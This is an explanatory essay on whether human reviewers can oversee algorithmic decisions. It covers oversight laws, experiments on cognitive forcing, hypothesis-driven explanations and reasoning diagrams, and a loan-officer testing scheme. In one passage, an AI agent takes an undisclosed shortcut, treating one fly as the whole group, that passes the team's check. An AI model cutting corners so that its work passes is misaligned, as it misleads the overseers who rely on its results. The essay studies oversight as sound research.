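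The worker finds out only after the decision, when the employer must give written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a description of the data used. Penalties go up to 500 dollars per violation. Only public authorities can enforce the law, so a dismissed worker cannot sue under it. An earlier bill would have required advance notice of the systems in use, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

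### Do these laws ask for something people can't do?

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, Green wrote, the policies give officials a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the results.

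The reviewer may then be held responsible. SmarterArticles describes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A loan officer who signs 200 refusals in an afternoon may be blamed for them despite having little control over any of them.

Green would shift attention from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this scheme, before introducing its tool, Allegheny County would have had to test whether call screeners could recognize wrong scores. Researchers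 could study that question only because the tool malfunctioned.

Green wrote about government, and a private lender has no electorate to approve its model. But a financial regulator could demand the same evidence from a lender, and the proposal does not depend on the algorithm being used by government.

Green's conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms may be too general. The Allegheny screeners often didn't follow scores that were wrong, and the teams studied by Grimon and Mills probably outperformed their algorithm. These cases are consistent with Green's proposal, which would allow human oversight where evidence supports it, but they suggest that lawmakers should ask under what conditions people can oversee a system rather than assume that they can't.

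A stronger reply is that approving a system in advance cannot correct an error in a particular file. A lender could pass every test that Green proposes and still refuse someone because of an out-of-date salary. Someone must then be able to check the payslip and reverse the decision. That reviewer is also better placed to spot a mistake than an officer reviewing a queue of refusals, because the applicant has pointed to a possible error and supplied evidence of it. But this kind of review protects only people who challenge a decision, while the safeguards Green proposes would also protect those who never do.

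## Which designs get people to check the reasons?

When an applicant doesn't challenge a refusal, the loan officer has only the file and the model's output, and signing is easiest. A lender can try to change that by adjusting when the officer sees the model's answer, how the screen presents the reasons, and how much time and authority the officer has. Experiments cover changes to the screen much better than changes to the officer's time and authority.

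### Making people think first

Some doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt a first impression before it becomes a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea, called *cognitive forcing*, to AI advice. They suspected that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general opinion of how good it is, and rarely judge each explanation on its content. Someone who has to pause, or commit to an answer first, should have an idea of their own to compare with the advice.

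In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and the reasons immediately. In the forcing designs, they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

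| Measure | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary designs. Judging from these averages, when the AI was right, people found the main source about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones, so rejecting more correct advice probably canceled out the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell whether answering first works better than waiting.

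Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the evidence is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again were only slightly lower, and the differences were not significant. However, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which fits the ratings in the first RoboLeader experiment.

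The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who found the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. A 30-second wait on each of 200 refusals would also add 100 minutes to the officer's work.

People who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation can still be influenced by it. Participants in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues also decided first, but the AI's reasoning drew them toward agreement. Experts may instead use the AI's advice too little. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who made their own judgment first were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

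### Withholding the verdict

An officer can't copy a recommendation that isn't on the screen. Using the same kind of vehicle missions as the Recommender experiments, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) independently varied how much extra information the display gave and whether it recommended a vehicle. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

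People judged the accuracy of the displayed information better when they had no recommendation, but they chose the better vehicle more often when they had one, so noticing a fault and making a good decision seem to be different skills. Without a recommendation, a loan officer might be more likely to notice an out-of-date salary but worse at weighing it against the rest of the file, a task formulas tend to do better than people.

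In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) proposes replacing the recommendation with evidence for and against each option. Miller objects that ordinary explanations justify a single answer, so they don't help someone who doubts that answer assess the alternatives. Miller compares a friend called Bluster, who always gives an opinion and defends it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and points out the strengths and weaknesses. When Miller surveyed an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

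Miller intended this approach for fairly important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore. It might suit a review of one disputed mortgage, but it would not suit working through a queue of 200 refusals.

To test the proposal, Le and colleagues calculated a *weight of evidence* for each fact:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is a possible answer, such as "this applicant will repay", and x is a fact about the case. Suppose 20% of borrowers who repaid had been in their jobs for under a year, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. The weight of a short time in the job is ln(0.20/0.30), or −0.41, so it counts against repayment. The permanent contract that tripled the odds of repayment would have a weight of ln 3, or +1.10. If the facts are independent within each group, you can add their weights to the logarithm of the starting odds.

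In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so lower is better.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
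|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, with evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence about the model's answer, but not the answer | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three prices, no recommendation | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence about all three prices made better judgments and took no longer. They agreed with the model's wrong answers about 21 percentage points less often than people who saw a recommendation, but they also disagreed with its right answers about 7 points more often. The gain outweighed the loss because the model was wrong half the time. Assuming both errors are equally serious and the rates stay the same, the loss would outweigh the gain with any model that was wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

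The evidence also came from the model, so it could be misleading. For one expensive house, the model gave only favorable evidence about a medium price and strong evidence against a high one, and every participant chose medium.

Results were less encouraging in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), where 375 participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The group that could click to see the evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score (0.230), compared with 0.200 for participants with no help and 0.173 for those given only a recommendation. These differences were not significant, and each participant made only four estimates. The group that could open the evidence took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the other two groups.

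Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence every time. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the characteristics on average, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. They may have partly relied on the evidence instead of examining the case themselves, which is the habit Miller wanted to prevent.

The buttons don't fully explain why the two experiments had different results, because another of Kornowicz's groups saw the evidence automatically and didn't do significantly better either. The comparison groups may matter more. Le and colleagues had no group that saw a recommendation without reasons and no group that worked without AI. Their experiment suggests that evidence about every option is better than a recommendation with reasons, but it doesn't show that it is better than a score alone.

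### Drawing the reasoning as a diagram

A raw trace can be so long that a reader gives up on it. The tool in *ReTrace* divides a trace into phases with short summaries, and readers can open each phase to see the original text. One version shows the phases as blocks and another shows them on a timeline. Eighteen people used both versions and a raw trace, with a different problem for each format.

With the diagrams, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy (a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw trace). But they were no better at judging whether the model's answer was correct. Of the 18, 17 judged correctly with the raw trace, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. They also didn't finish significantly faster. The problems were too easy to test error detection well. One asked how many clips a girl had sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in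 May.

Participants' impressions were much more favorable. They found the blocks less demanding to work with than the raw trace, and 17 preferred one of the diagrams. A diagram can evidently help people follow a model's reasoning, and feel that they have followed it, without making them better at judging the answer.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 204 people. A language model set out its argument as a map, with a few words in each box and lines showing which statements supported or opposed others. Half the participants saw the map and half saw the same content as organized text. Some solved verbal logic puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, and others solved visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. Everyone gave an initial answer, read the argument, and then gave a final answer. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer.

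| Effect of the map compared with text | Word puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 14 points fewer | No significant change |
| Wrong answers corrected | 13 points more | 23 points fewer |
| Right answers rejected | No significant change | 19 points more |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |
| Perceived workload | Higher | Higher |

For both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format they did worse with. The map helped with word puzzles, probably because each box held one inference that readers could check against the puzzle. Most of the benefit came on the harder puzzles, where people with the map followed wrong answers 20 percentage points less often. In the visual puzzles, people with the map had to match abstract statements in the boxes to details of the pictures, and many asked for the relevant shapes to be marked on the pictures.

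A written case for refusing a loan is more like the word puzzles. An officer could look at the box that leads from "eight months in the job" to "unstable income" and judge whether the second follows from the first. But the errors in the experiment may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, because Wang and colleagues had the model defend wrong answers picked at random. When they checked a sample of these arguments, half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence and 43% included false or invented evidence. As with cognitive forcing, the benefit seemed to go mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

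### Letting people choose, and warning them

Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia let operators choose how much of the automation's reasoning to see, and found that the operators were no more accurate than with a fixed display. The team had thought that people might value the information more if they had asked for it, and might ask for it when a decision was risky or difficult. A lender that hides the reasons behind a "show details" button should therefore not assume that officers will click it when it matters.

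*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a warning that appeared when people's trust in the automation didn't match its reliability. The warning told them to take their time and check the display carefully. It had no effect on accuracy, but a fuller display improved it.

A warning like this gives an officer a reason to be careful but doesn't show where to look. Confidence labels have the same weakness. The short reasons in the first RoboLeader experiment, which named the hazard, did better. On a loan officer's screen, "The salary on file is from last year; compare it with the payslip" would probably be more useful than "Please review carefully", although none of these experiments compared such messages directly.

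### Time, authority and the cost of disagreeing

A better screen won't help an officer who has no time to use it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines what people need to oversee AI agents. Passi and Singh did much of their fieldwork with a computational biology team testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can observe what it is doing, and have enough control over it. They say companies too often supply a pause button without giving users a way to tell when to press it.

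One of their examples shows why an overseer sometimes has to check how an agent reached its answer. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result was close enough to pass the team's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's procedure.

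Checking every procedure this way would take too long. Passi and Singh describe another system, in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. The report therefore recommends showing people selected cues that they can act on. For example, a biologist in the laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it can miss other errors, such as labels that are off by one video frame.

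The loan officer's time is just as limited. An eight-hour day allows 2.4 minutes for each of 200 refusals. If checking two stated facts takes four minutes, as in the earlier example, the officer can check only 120 files a day. If one file in 20 then needs a full 30-minute review, the total falls to about 87 files. A lender that expects 200 a day has in effect decided that the officer will sign most of them unread. It would do better to choose which files get a proper check, such as those with estimates near the threshold or old data.

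Officers also need the authority to act on what they find. Passi and Singh advise organizations to specify who can stop an automated process, order it to run again, or contest an output before anyone relies on it. Organizations should also count this work as part of the job and provide training and staff for it. With this authority, the loan officer could hold back the refusal letter, correct the file, run the model again and approve the loan.

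Even an officer with all these powers may find it easier to agree. If accepting a refusal takes one click but overriding it takes a form and a conversation with a manager, the lender is making disagreement harder, much as the Allegheny hotline did with its mandatory label. Overriding also exposes officers to more blame, because the lender can see when an approved applicant defaults but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid. Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", but they did not measure how much the risk of blame discourages disagreement. A lender could reduce the imbalance by asking for a short reason for either decision and by judging officers on many files instead of one bad loan.

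A note that the officer writes after reading the model's reasons may merely repeat them, as happened with the specialists in causal inference. A more informative record would show which documents the officer opened, which facts they checked, and what they thought before seeing the recommendation. Recording that initial view amounts to a forcing design and takes the same extra time.

These recommendations are plausible, but they rest on observation and argument. None of the studies described here randomly gave some reviewers more time or authority and measured whether they caught more errors.

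### Measuring whether explanations work

A lender could run its own experiment by planting known errors in test files and comparing how many of them officers catch with and without explanations. Researchers do this routinely, as Wang and colleagues did with their five wrong arguments, but a lender would have to adapt the method to ordinary work.

The lender would start with copies of real files or invented applications for which it knows the right decision under its own rules. It would add an error to some of them that turns an approval into a refusal. For example, it could change the recorded salary from 38,000 to 28,000 without changing the payslip, or delete the record of a new job that is still mentioned in the notes of a phone call. It would then run the altered files through the model and use the explanations the software produced, because explanations written by hand could not show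 whether the real ones hide errors.

Some files should contain errors that don't change the decision, as in the Recommender experiment. The planted errors should be fairly rare and spread over several weeks, because people may check more carefully when they expect to find mistakes. Officers can know that the lender runs such tests without knowing which files are involved. The software must prevent a decision about a test file from affecting a real applicant.

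The lender should show each test file with an explanation to some officers and with only a score to others, assigned at random. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four categories that would help classify the results. A person can follow correct advice, follow wrong advice, make a "corrective override" of wrong advice, or make a "detrimental override" of correct advice. The lender should count both kinds of override, since explanations could increase either.

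A useful test needs a fair number of planted errors. Suppose officers reject 30% of them when shown a score alone, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. The lender then needs about 160 planted errors with each display, or more if some officers are much better than others. Twenty officers could be enough if each saw 16 planted errors, eight with each display. If one file in 20 contained a planted error, each officer would work through 320 files.

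*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that many recent studies record people's own decisions before they see the advice. Researchers can then tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But deciding first can itself reduce overreliance. If officers don't normally decide first, a test that requires it will probably make their everyday checking look better than it is.

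The lender can learn more by recording the steps that lead to an override. The figures in this table are invented.

| What officers did, out of 160 planted salary errors | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the payslip | 64 | 96 |
| Reported that the salary was wrong | 56 | 88 |
| Overrode the refusal | 48 | 52 |

In this example, the explanation is good at getting officers to check, since they find 32 more errors with it. But they override only four more refusals, probably because they don't feel able to act on what they find or don't realize that the correct salary would change the decision. A lender that looked only at the correct rejection rate (30% and 33%) would conclude that the explanation was nearly useless and might redesign the screen. If officers had opened few payslips, the lender would have reason to look at the wording of the explanation and the time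 allowed for each file.

The lender should also track what happens to the loans officers approve, because planted errors can't show whether officers are right to override real refusals. Suppose that, over a year, officers override 40 refusals with scores alone and 26 of those applicants repay. With explanations, on a similar set of files, they override 80 and 48 repay. With the same gains and losses of 1,000 per loan as before, the lender's profit from overrides rises from 12,000 to 16,000, even though the share who repay falls from 65% to 60%. Profit rises because 22 of the 40 additional applicants repay, or 55%, which is above the lender's threshold of 50%.

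These figures cover only the applicants whom officers approved. To estimate how many good applicants the officers missed, the lender would have to approve a few of the remaining refused applicants at random and see who repaid. Fifty such loans to applicants with a 0.40 chance of repaying would cost the lender about 10,000 on average.
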